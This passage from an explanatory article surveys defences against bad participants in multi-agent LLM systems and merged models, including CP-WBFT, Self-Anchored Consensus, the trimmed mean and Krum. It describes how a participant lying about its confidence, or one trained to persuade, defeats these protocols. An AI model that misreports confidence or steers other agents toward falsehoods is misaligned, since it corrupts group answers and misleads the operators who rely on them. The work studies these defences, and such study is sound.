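The filter helped even when every participant was honest. With 15 participants, it leaves only the middle three numbers, which are usually close together, so part of its benefit probably comes from giving the models an easier task. The bad participants also pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter was certain to remove their numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated opponent could keep its numbers within the range of the honest ones.

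### Filtering answers that are not numbers

Unlike numbers, answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon" have no middle value, so researchers who adapt these protocols to ordinary questions need another way to rank messages.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a method in which each participant adopts any neighbour's answer that has a higher confidence score than its own. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The paper reports that this works with six bad participants out of seven, whereas the classical limit is two.

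That claim depends on what counts as bad. The bad participants were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the tests used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models do well on them and weak ones badly. In one mathematics test, the seven participants averaged 70% before the method was applied. Even if the one good participant was always right, the six bad ones must have been right 65% of the time. A hostile participant would not give correct answers that often. Another version of the method reads confidence from a model's internal calculations instead of asking the model for it. In that version, the average started at 14.3%, as it would if only the good participant was right, and reached 100% when all the participants could communicate with each other. But this version needs access to every model's internal calculations, which an operator doesn't have when the participants are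 closed online services.

A participant that lies about its confidence can defeat the simpler version. If six honest participants give the right answer with confidence 0.9 and one liar gives a wrong answer with confidence 1.0, the rule requires all six to switch to the liar's answer.

Lee and colleagues ran this test with four strong models, two weaker ones and one liar that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They also tested their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each participant ignores the confidence its neighbours claim and scores their answers itself. The participant then discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of the six honest participants when all participants could communicate with each other.

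| Method and test | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, common sense | 81% | 17% |
| SAC, common sense | 81% | 81% |
| CP-WBFT, mathematics | 62% | 50% |
| SAC, mathematics | 63% | 63% |

The common-sense test had only 30 questions, but the difference on it is far too large to be due to chance. SAC prevented the damage but did little more. A majority vote of the honest participants after discussion scored 83.3% on common sense and 78% on mathematics, while the strong models had averaged 83% and 81% before discussion. An operator who knew which models were strong could have used one of them alone with similar accuracy.

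SAC in effect makes every participant a supervisor, so it shares a supervisor's weakness of being open to persuasion. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every answer a participant keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable neighbour. But the participant itself awards those scores, and it may give a persuasive falsehood a high one. This may be why SAC gave only partial protection when Ju and colleagues tested it against an insider trained to persuade. Model size may also have contributed, since their honest participants were much smaller than the GPT-5 models in Lee and colleagues' common-sense test. Training the honest participants to resist persuasion worked far better than SAC in Ju and colleagues' test. In other debates, adding a strong honest model from another family helped.

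### Robust averages and why specialists defeat them

The same idea applies to the weights of merged models, which have no messages to filter. Researchers developed robust averages for federated learning because a single malicious participant can move an ordinary average by any amount (*Cronus*, 2019).

Two such averages are the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few values for each weight and averages the rest. In the earlier example with changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0, dropping one value from each end gives a trimmed mean of 0.225, close to the median of 0.2. The two methods can give the same result in small pools. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four participants, both average the middle two values.

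Krum chooses one participant's entire set of changes. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes the rule for n participants of which at most f are bad:

1. For each participant, find the n − f − 2 others whose changes are closest to its own.
2. Add up the squared distances to them.
3. Select the participant with the smallest total.

Suppose five participants change a single weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 6.0, and one may be bad. For each change, Krum adds up the squared distances to the two nearest others, then selects the change with the smallest total. Here it selects 0.2, which has a total of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 6.0 has a total of about 63. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, where f is the number of bad ones, so a pool needs at least five to tolerate one bad participant.

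MultiKrum averages several of the participants with the smallest totals and often works better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust.

These rules work when honest participants resemble one another. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the intuition that honest changes form a cluster and bad ones fall outside it. According to *RobustFed* (2021), most such methods assume that the participants' data are alike, and Krum and the trimmed mean also need an upper limit on the number of bad participants.

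Specialists break that assumption because their changes have little in common. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles. Suppose five specialists have task vectors of length 1, exactly at right angles to each other, and a sixth model has learned almost nothing, so its task vector is close to zero. The squared distance between any two specialists is 2, while the squared distance from the sixth model to any specialist is about 1. With f = 1, Krum scores each model by adding its three smallest squared distances, which gives about 5 for each specialist (1 + 2 + 2) and about 3 for the sixth model. Krum selects the model with the lowest score, which here is the sixth, the only one without a speciality. Even if it had selected a specialist, the operator would have lost the other four.

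The trimmed mean, like the median, discards a change that only one specialist made, even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that when some categories are rarer than others in the training data, the median and Krum can learn only the common ones. It also gives an example of honest but skewed values whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, so the median is about a sixth too low.

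Robust averages are better suited to merging models that have all learned the same task, where a large disagreement is more suspicious. They might also suit pools that average next-token scores, because every participant is continuing the same text. In the earlier example with five sound participants and one bad one, averaging the logits cut the right token's probability from 90% to about 38%. Taking the median of the six probabilities would have left it at 90%.

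Operators of pools that combine logits or weights have little evidence on how to defend them. Yang and colleagues tested their removal methods only on routing and on models that exchange text, and they describe defending these other pools as an open question. Defences for merged models, which try to repair the weights after a bad model has joined, have mostly been tested on image classifiers.
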